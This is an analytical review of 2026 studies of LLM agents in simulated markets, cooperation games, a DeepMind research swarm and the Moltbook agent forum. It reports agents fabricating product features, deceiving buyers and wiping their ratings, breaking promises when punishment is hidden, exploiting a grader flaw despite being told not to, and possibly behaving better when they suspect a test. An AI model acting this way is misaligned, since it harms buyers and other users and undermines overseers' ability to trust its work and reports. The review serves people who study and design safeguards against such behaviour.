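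Disclosure matters because honesty can be expensive for the principal. In the 16-round markets of Erlei and Meub, sellers with the combined goal lost about $60 between them, while sellers with no stated goal made more than $130. Those with the combined goal charged around $3.40 for work that costs $4 on average if done properly. A principal who wants to make money would therefore avoid the combined goal, unless disclosing it to buyers attracted enough business at a price that covers the costs.

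In Erlei's experiment, the disclosed goals were always the real ones. But an anonymous seller on an open market can publish one prompt and run another. A buyer would need an attestation (a signed statement from a third party) to know which prompt the seller is using.

### Shared ratings and clean slates

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave buyers the shared record that Erlei and Meub left out. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Buyers left public ratings, but from a certain round onwards a seller could wipe its record and start again. A good product cost the seller $4 and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller therefore earned $6 by passing off a poor product as a good one, compared with $4 for honestly selling a good one.

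Sellers reset their records 10.6 times per run on average, or about once per seller. In separate interviews during the game, they chose to reset 63% of the time. But the question was worded as if every seller had many bad reviews because of past fraud, and some did not, so the 63% shows what sellers would choose in that position.

The team then let sellers back a claim with a deposit. A seller who claimed high quality put $8 at risk, and a buyer who had received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. A seller caught lying lost $2 on the sale. Deceptive sales fell from 46 to 14 per run, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. Buyers' combined gains rose from $776 to $1,485, and sellers' profits also rose. When the team told sellers that competitors were cutting prices, the deposit reduced deceptive sales by much less, from 10 to 8 per run.

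The buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. The result therefore doesn't show that shared ratings fail. GPT-4o deceived buyers in only 13% of sales in the market without deposits, which is surprising because deception always paid more. GPT-5.1 cheated nearly every time in the repair market, but the two markets differ in too many ways to show whether the model or the task explains the difference.

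### Penalising sellers for complaints

Deposits work well if a buyer can prove the product was poor, but a platform often has only complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation and tested it on 30 competing merchants, each a language model writing a listing for a product from a real catalogue. The researchers gave each merchant some of the product's true features and counted any added feature that the catalogue did not support as a fabrication.

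Under competitive pressure, the selling agents made up features even when explicitly told to list only true ones. Of the features they added, 63–80% were made up, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. When AI buyers saw an honest listing and one with made-up features for the same product, they preferred the dishonest listing at least 80% of the time, and nearly always with some models.

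The penalty lowers a merchant's rating, which in turn lowers its sales. Its size is

c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

D is the share of customers who complain, and τ is the level of complaints the platform does not penalise, because honest merchants get some too. The merchant's current rating, r, runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. λ makes the penalty harsher for highly rated merchants, whose customers check less carefully and so complain less often when misled.

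In the experiments, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6, so a merchant loses nothing if 5% of customers complain. If 17.5% complain, a merchant with a perfect rating loses 0.46c and one with a rating of 0.25 loses 0.19c.

Honest merchants kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 89–96% under five other penalties, including one without the forgiven margin. The rule also gave the best balance between protecting buyers and sparing honest merchants on all four models tested. An AI merchant told to stay just under the forgiven level misjudged it and lost its rating, although a merchant that calculated the level perfectly could fabricate a little without penalty. The approach fails if satisfied customers complain almost as often as misled ones.

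But the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. Fabrication fell only when the researchers added a note after a drop in the rating, telling the model that its last change was hurting it and should be reversed. When the note stayed in the model's memory, the share of fabricated features fell by about 60 percentage points on the two open-weight models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A standing explanation of how fabrication leads to complaints and lost sales did less, and about half of the added features were still made up.

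Yang and colleagues interpret the change as self-interest, because merchants that never lost any rating kept fabricating. But those merchants also never received the note, and the merchants that did may simply have been following it. The experiment had no group that received the note without actually losing rating.

In practice, it is unclear who would install such a note. A platform can warn a badly rated account, and it can reduce the account's sales, which protects buyers even if the merchant goes on lying. But it doesn't control the prompt or memory of an outside agent, and a principal who profits from made-up features has little reason to add a corrective. The merchants in this study also couldn't escape their ratings by opening new accounts.

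### Making the exchange itself safe

Another approach is to make cheating impossible during the trade, so that the parties need to know less about each other. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared this with seven alternatives. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each needed unit it consumed. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

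After 50 rounds, the researchers added four disruptive agents programmed to cheat in every trade. They raised the number to eight after round 100 and to sixteen, nearly half of all agents, after round 150. The table shows the average number of points honest agents earned.

| Condition | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the swap if both sides agree to use it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
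| Network rewiring | Agents drop trading partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can send messages but have no formal remedy | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score for every agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
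| Judicial | A victim pays to file a complaint and may win compensation | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation worked best, and honest agents earned more under it even as the number of cheats grew. The mediator was free and took one action to use, and neither side could cheat once both had agreed to it. Agents used it for 58% of trades. Contracts also offered protection in theory, but they took several steps to arrange, and agents completed less than a quarter as many trades with them as with communication alone.

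Public scores did worse than no formal remedy, possibly because every agent starts with a perfect score of 1 and each new trade counts for only a tenth of the updated score. A newly arrived cheat therefore looks as good as the most reliable veteran, and still has a score of 0.59 after cheating five times in a row. The agents also had little need for a score, because they already kept a record of every past partner.

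These private records seem to have worked fairly well. With communication only, honest agents' earnings fell by just 11% between the first 50 rounds and the last 50, despite the cheats. In the repair market, by contrast, buyers kept returning to sellers who had cheated them. Ng and Shen gave each agent a summary of how often each partner had cooperated, and told it to consider who had been reliable before acting. Cheating was also obvious, because the goods didn't arrive. Buyers may make better use of a record when it is already tallied and they are told to consult it.

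The ranking is uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only once. Most of the gaps were also there in the first 50 rounds, before any disruptive agent arrived. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for costly sanctions to agents leaving the punishing to others, a familiar problem in public goods experiments. If nobody had punished anyone, though, earnings should have matched those with communication only, but they were 41% lower from the start. The agents' use of sanctions probably caused some of the loss.

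The team then attacked the mediated market with disruptive agents that could write their own messages, and tried six versions of the agents' prompt. The most damaging version reduced honest agents' earnings by 13%. It had the agents mention a real trade and add an insinuation nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. An early version raised those earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen attribute this to extra trading activity, but it may also show how much results vary between runs.

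A mediator of this kind can confirm that two units of one good were traded for two of another, but not whether a car needed the expensive repair or whether a translation is accurate. Mediation therefore suits trades where a program can check delivery, and does little to solve the problem in Erlei and Meub's market.

### What a tester should vary

A market operator could run a similar simulation before launch to study how agents would behave on its market. The studies so far suggest varying four things separately.

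**Recognisability.** The tester should give sellers shuffled labels in some runs, permanent labels in others, and labels they can replace at a known cost in the rest. Replaceable labels most closely match the conditions of an open market, and neither Erlei and Meub nor Yang and colleagues tested them. Every condition should use the same sequence of customers and problems, so that the effect of harder jobs isn't mistaken for an effect of the labels. It would also help not to tell the agents which round is the last, because a known ending gives sellers a reason to cheat that most real markets lack.

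An experiment could show buyers no record of past sales, only their own purchases, or everyone's. Buyers should have too little money to buy everything, so that a seller with a bad record can lose business. New accounts should start with a score that reflects how little anyone knows about them.

A tester should vary the seller's stated goal, comparing at least no goal, a goal of maximising profit and a goal that includes the buyer's interests. The tester should show buyers the goal in some runs. Some markets should contain sellers with different goals and models. Otherwise buyers will have no better seller to switch to, and even a perfect record of sellers' behaviour will look useless.

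The simplest way to check whether buyers act on sellers' records is to replace some AI buyers with a short program that never buys again from a seller that has cheated it. If sellers become more honest with these buyers, the labels were adequate and the AI buyers were failing to act on them. If sellers keep cheating while their sales collapse, the model is not responding to the loss, and the operator will have to rely on remedies that work without that response, such as mediation or blocking the account's sales.

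## Testing how agents behave in groups when their acts are not attributed to them

A cheated buyer can at least take its business elsewhere. Members of a group often can't, because they all live with the result of what the others do to a shared pool of money, a forum or a library of files. Researchers have run many experiments on groups of "anonymous" agents, but they use the word for at least four different things:

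- Hidden contributions: agents see what the group achieved but not what each member put in.
- Hidden names: agents see one another's choices but cannot connect them to anyone's past conduct.
- Hidden models: agents know one another by name but not which language model each one runs on.
- Hidden punishers: an agent loses money without learning who took it or why.

A result about one of these conditions gives an operator little evidence about the others. For example, an agent that gives less when nobody can see its contribution may behave the same whether or not others know it runs on Claude.

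### Hidden contributions

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, ran 108 public goods games, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by holding back. Each game had ten agents and lasted ten rounds. The agents started with 10 tokens each, and in every round they chose what share of their wealth to put into a common pool. The software tripled the pool and divided it equally among all ten, so an agent finished the round with

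tokens kept + 3 × (all tokens given) ÷ 10

and carried that wealth into the next round. If everyone gives 10 tokens, everyone gets 30. An agent that keeps its 10 while the other nine give everything gets 37, and the others get 27. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 10. A token returns only 0.3 to the agent that gives it, so holding back always pays more in a single round.

After every round, the agents in half of the games saw what each member had given, while those in the other half saw only the group's average. The agents could not fine or expel anyone, so the only way to respond to a free-rider was to give less, which also hurt generous members.

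When contributions were hidden, the share of their wealth that agents gave fell by about 3.1 percentage points per round. Showing contributions cancelled this decline. Agents typically gave about 55% at the start, so if the trend were linear, by the tenth round they would give about 27% in a hidden group and still 55% in a visible one. These figures apply to DeepSeek-V3, the analysis's baseline. GPT-4.1's contributions fell faster, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give more as the game went on.

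Some groups also included one or two simple programs that gave away everything in every round. In a group of ten, one such altruist had about the same effect as visibility (2.9 points per round), and two had a larger effect (4.3 points). But the agents in these groups gave less relative to what they expected from others, so they were partly free-riding on the altruists.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the cooperation lasted. In an eleventh round, each agent played once with "9 new strangers" and no altruists, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Agents from groups with altruists gave no more than agents from groups without them. How much an agent gave depended most on its model. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini gave much more and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

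GPT-4.1 was more generous to strangers only after being in a visible group with two altruists, so some of its cooperation carried over from that setting alone. Hu and colleagues call its cooperation in those groups a mask, and argue that its return to self-interest once the scrutiny ended confirms this. The carryover makes the evidence for a mask weaker than they suggest.

The comparison between groups with and without altruists also doesn't show whether visibility alone has a lasting effect, and Hu and colleagues do not report that effect separately. Still, a forum operator shouldn't assume that an agent that behaves well on a closely watched site will behave well on the next one. Playing the game did not retrain the models, so each agent could retain lessons only through the short summary it carried forward.

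### Seeing others and being seen

Showing agents each other's contributions tells them what the others did and also lets them work out that the others know what they did. Other experiments come closer to separating these two effects, and they suggest that seeing what others do can be harmful.

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran a similar game with ten agents using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Every agent could see the pool's total, and the researchers varied how many other members' past contributions each agent could also see. The prompt listed the agents a player could observe, but not those who could observe the player.

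The group did best when agents had little or no information about each other. Total earnings over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less, were 9,299 when agents saw only the pool and 5,514 when they all saw each other. Under the game's payoff rule, these totals mean that agents gave about two thirds of their tokens in the first case and less than 30% in the second, where they mostly copied low contributions. In games where copying helps the group, such as agreeing on a common target, more information helped or made little difference.

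This result contradicts Hu and colleagues' only if visibility always has the same effect on behavior. Agents may instead copy what they see others doing, in which case visibility would spread whatever behavior is already common. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two studies used different models, payoffs and prompts.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether agents cooperate more when they expect their choices to be seen. The agents played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Some were told that future opponents would see their choice, and others that it was anonymous and would not be recorded. Telling agents that their choice would be seen raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in models trained to reason at length before answering, and by 3.9 points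 in ordinary instruction-following models. All five models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

That effect is modest, and an audience may change what an agent says more than what it does. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares agents' public statements in debates with their off-the-record answers. Under social pressure to agree, agents often moved towards an important counterpart's position in public, while their private answers diverged from their public statements. A forum operator who reads only public posts could mistake this agreement for a shared view.

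### Hidden names

An agent's record can affect how others treat it only if they can connect the record to the agent. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested how much that connection matters, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents with handles such as A1 and A8 belonged to two arbitrary teams. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a teammate and an outsider, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made a series of one-off choices in which it could also keep points for itself.

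By then most models favoured their teammates heavily. They still did so when Chen hid the team labels but left the handles visible. Earlier researchers had taken this persistence as a sign of lasting group bias. But when Chen also gave the two candidates new handles, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.6 points to 0.1 on Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed that the agents had been recognising individuals by their handles.

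When the team labels were visible, new handles made almost no difference on most models, because agents judged a stranger by its team. Whitewashing may therefore help an agent less in a market that also displays a label such as the agent's provider, because others may judge the new account by that provider's other agents. On 11 of the 15 models, members gave about nine points to an established teammate and one to an agent that had just joined. Friedman and Resnick's dues for newcomers seem to arise here without anyone designing them.

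Chen also wrote artificial histories to find out what the agents were responding to. When the log showed an agent's own team favouring the other side, agents on every model did the same. When a teammate had been stingy to the agent and an outsider had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models sided with the outsider, and the four smallest sided with the team. Stronger models therefore make better use of a named record, at least when the log is short and accurate.

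de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, show how much a reputation can influence agents even if it is uninformative. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. Before the game, the researchers described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, and they varied this independently of how the partner would actually play. The models cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% with those described as competitive.

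The partner's conduct mattered much more than its reputation. The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. So a cheat gains some goodwill from a false reputation, but loses much of it once the other agent has dealt with it directly. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for ways of sustaining cooperation, similarly found reputation records significantly less effective than repeated play with the same partner.

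These two experiments vary what agents know about others. They don't test whether an agent behaves worse when its own name is hidden, a concern operators often cite as a reason to require names.

### Hidden models

Operators sometimes propose labelling each agent with the model it runs on. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that showing these labels to other agents can make a group work less well. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models into games that the group won or lost together. In one, the agents had to elect a leader by a three-quarters majority.

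When the agents could see each other's model family, they tended to agree more with agents that had the same label. On average the groups took 30% more rounds to decide, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The same pattern appeared when the researchers shuffled the labels so that they were false, or replaced them with colours, but not when there were no labels. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from other agents while the operator keeps them on file for accountability.

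*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) gives another reason to hide model names. Agents behaved more alike when they saw real model names than when they saw neutral names such as Agent-A. A market that relies on independent reviews from different models could lose some of that independence by displaying the models' names.

Model names could also help an agent cheat, because it could use what is known about its partner's model to decide when to defect. De Melo and colleagues found that in the last round against a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated.

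*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that revealing model names made no difference. But it tested this in mixed groups where nearly all the agents were already cooperating, so there was little room for improvement. Those groups also had a manager who could punish free-riders, which may have mattered more than the names.

### Hidden punishers

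Seyedin and colleagues used groups of five agents. The agents received 20 tokens each round and could contribute to a pool that grew by 60% before the group shared it. Each group elected a manager from among its members. Only the manager saw what each member gave, and it could spend its budget to take tokens from some and reward others. Before contributing, agents could announce how much they would give, and the researchers counted a clear gap between what an agent announced and what it gave as deception.

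In some games, everyone saw whom the manager punished and why. In others, an agent that lost tokens did not learn who had taken them or why, and nobody else saw anything. When punishment was hidden, the share of deceptive promises rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok 3. Qwen Plus broke about a fifth of its promises in both conditions, and DeepSeek V3 broke none.

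Seyedin and colleagues conclude that honest models begin to cheat when punishment is anonymous, but a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence for this. They ran only a handful of games per condition and don't report how much results varied between games. Their appendix also lists runs for only four of the six models in the text. Since only the manager could punish, the target could easily guess who had done it. Hiding the punisher mainly removed the explanation for the punishment and the public example it set, so if the effect is real, it supports publishing the reasons for a penalty.

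The same study by Seyedin and colleagues provides some evidence that a sanction added little to Grok's rate of contribution once the agents could talk. Grok contributed in 16% of rounds with neither talk nor a manager, in 95% with talk alone, and in every round with both.

Mixed groups allow a fairer comparison because their agents could talk in both conditions. With a manager, members contributed something in 99–100% of rounds. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixtures that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the one that did not. Four Claude agents also kept a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager. Sanctions seem to matter most when a group has members who would otherwise free-ride and too few reliable contributors to influence them.

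### A forum where agents could see the cheating

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment with 100 agents that resembles a real forum more closely than these games do. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. They had a public board, private messages and a library that automatically shared every proof the grader accepted. They were told not to cheat and that any submission that tried to bypass the checks would be rejected.

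The agents had handles such as prover-theta and prover-beta as pseudonyms within the experiment. It is less clear whether every file in the library carried its submitter's handle. The agents could evidently trace at least some of the cheating, because some reported cheating peers and demanded that the organisers strip those peers of credit.

After 57 minutes the group had honestly solved 37 problems. Prover-theta then found a flaw that made the grader accept worthless proofs. Other agents learned the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

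| Conduct | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed the cheating | 62% |

The headline figure of 14% understates how tempting the flaw was, because most agents never knew about it. Of the 38 that did, 14 (about 37%) cheated. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

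Because the library was visible to all, some agents learned from it how to cheat, and honest agents discovered from it what was happening. One objector tested the flaw, declined to use it and warned everyone on the public board. Another complained to three peers and began a boycott. But the objectors could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. They sent complaints to a feedback channel that nobody was reading. Some agents saw cheats go unpunished, and one concluded that the threat in the instructions was "a bluff".

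Visible acts and a written rule were not enough to prevent cheating in this experiment. It had no comparison group with hidden handles, so it can't show whether hiding them would have led to more cheating.

Attribution can still work without a formal penalty if the offender needs something from the others. In another of Chen's tests, agents divided points after two named teammates had mistreated them. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the victims punished the offender by giving it about zero out of ten. DeepMind's cheating agents needed nothing from their peers, and each problem closed as soon as one agent had a proof accepted, so a boycott by honest agents left more problems for the cheats. An operator should therefore ask what members of a forum can withhold from an account with a bad record. If they can withhold nothing and no moderator can act on the names, attribution will mostly help people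 describe the damage afterwards.

### From games to deployed agents

In all of these experiments, the researchers were effectively the only principal, and no agent could choose to return under a new name. The results are therefore evidence about the models' dispositions, but they don't show how a principal with money at stake would respond to the same rules.

Small changes in the set-up can also produce large changes in behaviour. In Chen's experiments, a bare team label created about 6 points of favouritism on a typical model when the agent lost nothing by being generous, but only about 2 when it could keep the points. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1-mini. Chen cites a review which found that 90% of studies of simulated agent societies broke at least one principle of valid design. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) similarly argues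 that in simulated commerce, the test environment partly creates the behaviour that researchers attribute to the agent.

An operator who tests a model among copies of itself could miss how it will behave in a group that behaves less fairly. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model Chen tested, split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when it played with its own copies. But after Chen gave it an artificial history in which each team favoured its own members, it favoured its teammates by 5.6 points. The copies had started out fair, so they had seen only fair behaviour to imitate.

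Agents may also realise that they are being tested, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. One of DeepMind's objectors, prover-phi, guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to see whether agents would cheat. The guess was partly wrong, because the researchers had set out to study collaboration.

The general pattern is more reliable than any of the percentages. Agents copied what they saw others do in Ilami and Heydari's games, in Chen's teams and in DeepMind's library, although the tasks and models had little in common. On an open forum, a Sybil attacker could use this to influence honest agents without deceiving them about any fact. In Hu and colleagues' games, a single programmed altruist among ten agents almost cancelled the decline. Someone running a few dozen accounts might be able to make cheating look normal in the same way, though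 none of these experiments tested this.

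## Finding out who is behind the accounts on a forum for agents

A forum operator who suspects that one person runs a few dozen accounts has to find out who is behind them. Moltbook, the best-studied forum for AI agents, shows how difficult that is. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026 as a site where only agents may post, comment and vote, while people watch. It looks much like Reddit, with thousands of topic boards and a reputation score called karma. Within days, accounts there had founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and discussed a secret language. The site made international news, but the significance of these posts depended on who was behind them.

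### What a claim proves

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent registers with a single request to the site, and its owner then claims it by confirming an email address and posting on X. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that claiming an agent is optional.

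A claim shows that somebody controls an X account and an email address. It doesn't show that an AI writes the posts, because the site receives the same kind of request whether a model or a person wrote the text. A Wired journalist got in within a week by copying the commands that agents use. A claim also doesn't show that two agents have different owners, since one person can open several X accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 71.1% of the owners' X accounts they examined had neither a picture nor a bio.

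Duplicate accounts can also be innocent. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent that registered a second account because it had forgotten the first.

### What the exposed database showed

At the end of January, 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of any agent on the site and post as it. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz could also edit existing posts, and that Nagli said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. So even the account name on a post from the site's first days is weak evidence of where the post came from.

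The count of 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million agents also came from this database (Tran, 2026, *Lessons from Moltbook*). That averages roughly 88 agents per owner, but the distribution is very uneven. According to Neowin, one researcher said his agent had registered 500,000 accounts by itself, which would be a third of the total.

Linked X accounts suggest almost the opposite. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 of them by early March, and all but eight had exactly one agent. In *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset built for detecting coordinated agents, Schlicht's X account is linked to 2,328 agents and the next largest to four. This fits the earlier evidence if most of the 1.5 million accounts were empty registrations that nobody claimed. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from their count that Moltbook had no bot farms, but this doesn't follow, because someone running a bot farm could use a different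 X account for each agent.

### Reading the posting rhythm

Because the accounts' records contained so little information about who was behind them, Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify human involvement from when the accounts posted. The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over the site's first two weeks.

The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent to check the site. Moltbook's instructions initially set the interval at four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post whenever an idea strikes will disturb the rhythm. Li's procedure has four steps:

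1. Take every account with at least five posts, and ignore its comments, which are often immediate reactions to something else.
2. List the times between consecutive posts, dropping any under one second as duplicates.
3. Divide the standard deviation of these intervals by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation, which is 0 for a perfectly regular account.
4. Label accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and leave the rest as ambiguous.

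Only 9,838 accounts, about 18%, had enough posts. Of these, Li labelled 15.3% autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% ambiguous.

Take two invented records with six posts each. An agent on its own schedule posts at intervals of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.63, so the score is 0.16. An owner prompting an agent by hand leaves intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 4 and 14 hours. The mean is again 4, but the standard deviation is about 5.2 and the score is 1.29. The method labels both correctly. Small changes make it fail on both:

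| What is really happening | Hours between posts | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on its own schedule | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.16 | Autonomous |
| Owner prompting by hand | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 4, 14 | 1.29 | Human-influenced |
| The same agent, with one 44-hour outage | 3, 4, 4, 4, 44 | 1.36 | Human-influenced |
| The same owner, writing posts in advance and releasing them with a timer | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | Autonomous |

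The outage in the third row is realistic, because Moltbook went offline for about that long during the study. Li mentions removing very short intervals but not this long one. If that interval stayed in, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole two weeks, except during the shutdown, would score 1.02 and count as human-influenced. Li's results suggest this may have happened, since 39–48% of accounts looked autonomous over three-day windows after the site came back, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks.

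Agents can also post irregularly because they don't post at every heartbeat. An agent that posts at a random quarter of its heartbeats will score about 0.87 in the long run. On 5 February, in the middle of the study, Moltbook shortened the heartbeat to 30 minutes, which would make an agent that followed the new schedule look irregular.

Other measurements confirm that irregular timing doesn't mean a human is posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest long-lasting agents had irregular timing, but their typical gaps were under four minutes and the most active one had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so they were obviously programs working in bursts. The study counted comments as well as posts, which makes bursts more likely. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two tests to the same set of agents. Li's threshold flagged 20.1% as human-influenced, while a test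 for signs of a human timetable, such as little posting overnight and silences of more than 12 hours, flagged 8.8%. The overnight test used US Eastern time, so it could easily miss an owner in Asia who posted by hand.

An earlier version of Li's paper, dated five days before the latest, classified 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. It included accounts with three posts and covered a shorter period. The percentages evidently depend heavily on such choices, and none is a reliable estimate of how many Moltbook accounts people operated.

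### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of accounts known to be human-run or self-running, so Li used the shutdown to check the method. When Moltbook fixed the security hole in its database, it reset every agent's key, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that people who were actively steering their agents would notice and reconnect first, while unattended agents would stay silent for longer.

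The paper probably overstates how much more common irregular timing was among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart. It reports 87.7% for those accounts and 36.9% overall, but both figures come unchanged from an earlier version that scored accounts differently. In the latest version, 54.8% of all accounts are irregular.

More seriously, the test may be partly circular. Any account that posted before the shutdown and again just after it has a very long gap in its record, and that gap raises its score, so some accounts may look human-influenced because they returned early. Li also attributes the high share of autonomous accounts in the days after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before human operators did, which is the opposite of the result the test relies on. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain. Li calls it 44 hours, but the times in the methods,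 from 31 January to 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February, the date in the introduction, would fit 44 hours.

A cleaner test would score accounts only on their posts from before the shutdown and then check which came back first. This would still identify attentive owners, who don't necessarily write the posts. An operator could do better by running its own accounts and counting how often the method misclassifies them. It could leave some on a schedule, prompt some by hand and use a script to feed prewritten posts to others. Li also recommends experiments in which researchers know which agents are prompted by humans.

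### Finding accounts that work together

Timing is more convincing evidence that several accounts share an operator, as in a Sybil attack. Li began with the four accounts that commented most: EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Together they wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those collected up to 5 February.

At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, on average. Independent bots watching the same feed could also comment close together, but they would probably do so sooner, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median first comment came 55 seconds after the post. Of the four accounts' comments with readable timestamps, 99.8% came on a single day, 5 February. These patterns are hard to explain without a shared script.

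Comparing the text of comments would not have caught these accounts, because their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts. Li acknowledges that several operators may have run them, or one operator using many different prompts.

The four accounts' share of comments then fell from 32.1% to 0.5% in the period from 5 to 10 February. In the abstract, Li attributes the fall to the platform's intervention, but the body of the paper describes no intervention and says only that the accounts stopped. The collection method changed at the same time, from gathering every comment to favouring busy posts, while the four accounts mostly targeted posts with few upvotes. Their activity clearly collapsed, but the size of the fall and the reason for it are less certain. The 32.1% figure also calls for caution, because the collected comments were only 11.6% of all those posted over the two weeks.

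In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) traced 7,179 spam posts from 31 January to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, probably run by the same operator. One of the accounts published 4,999 posts in a single minute.

### Whose ideas went viral

Li also identified the first account to mention each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous. Claims of consciousness, the lobster-themed religion Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with accounts whose timing was irregular. Hostility to humans began with an account whose timing was ambiguous. Li could not classify the first accounts to mention a secret language or to use the phrase "my human". That phrase is easily explained, since Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

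Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven, and stresses that none began with a clearly autonomous account. But only 15.3% of accounts were classified as autonomous. If the four themes with a classifiable author had started with accounts picked at random, there would be about a 51% chance that none of those accounts was autonomous. So even if the labels are right, the lack of an autonomous starting account is almost no evidence for or against Li's conclusion.

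The themes also became rarer after the shutdown, with anti-human content falling from 0.43% to 0.06% of posts. Li attributes the drop to people who stopped prompting for it, but the themes could also have faded the way jokes and fads do on human forums. Individual cases are better evidence. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. One slogan, ending "No more humans", appeared in 5,295 posts, all from the two spam accounts that 10a Labs identified.

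In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues are more willing to treat the religion and other institutions as products of the agents' interaction, although they ask whether the agents were only reproducing patterns from their training. They also found that pro-human posts outnumbered anti-human ones by 21 to 1, which shows how unrepresentative the headlines were.

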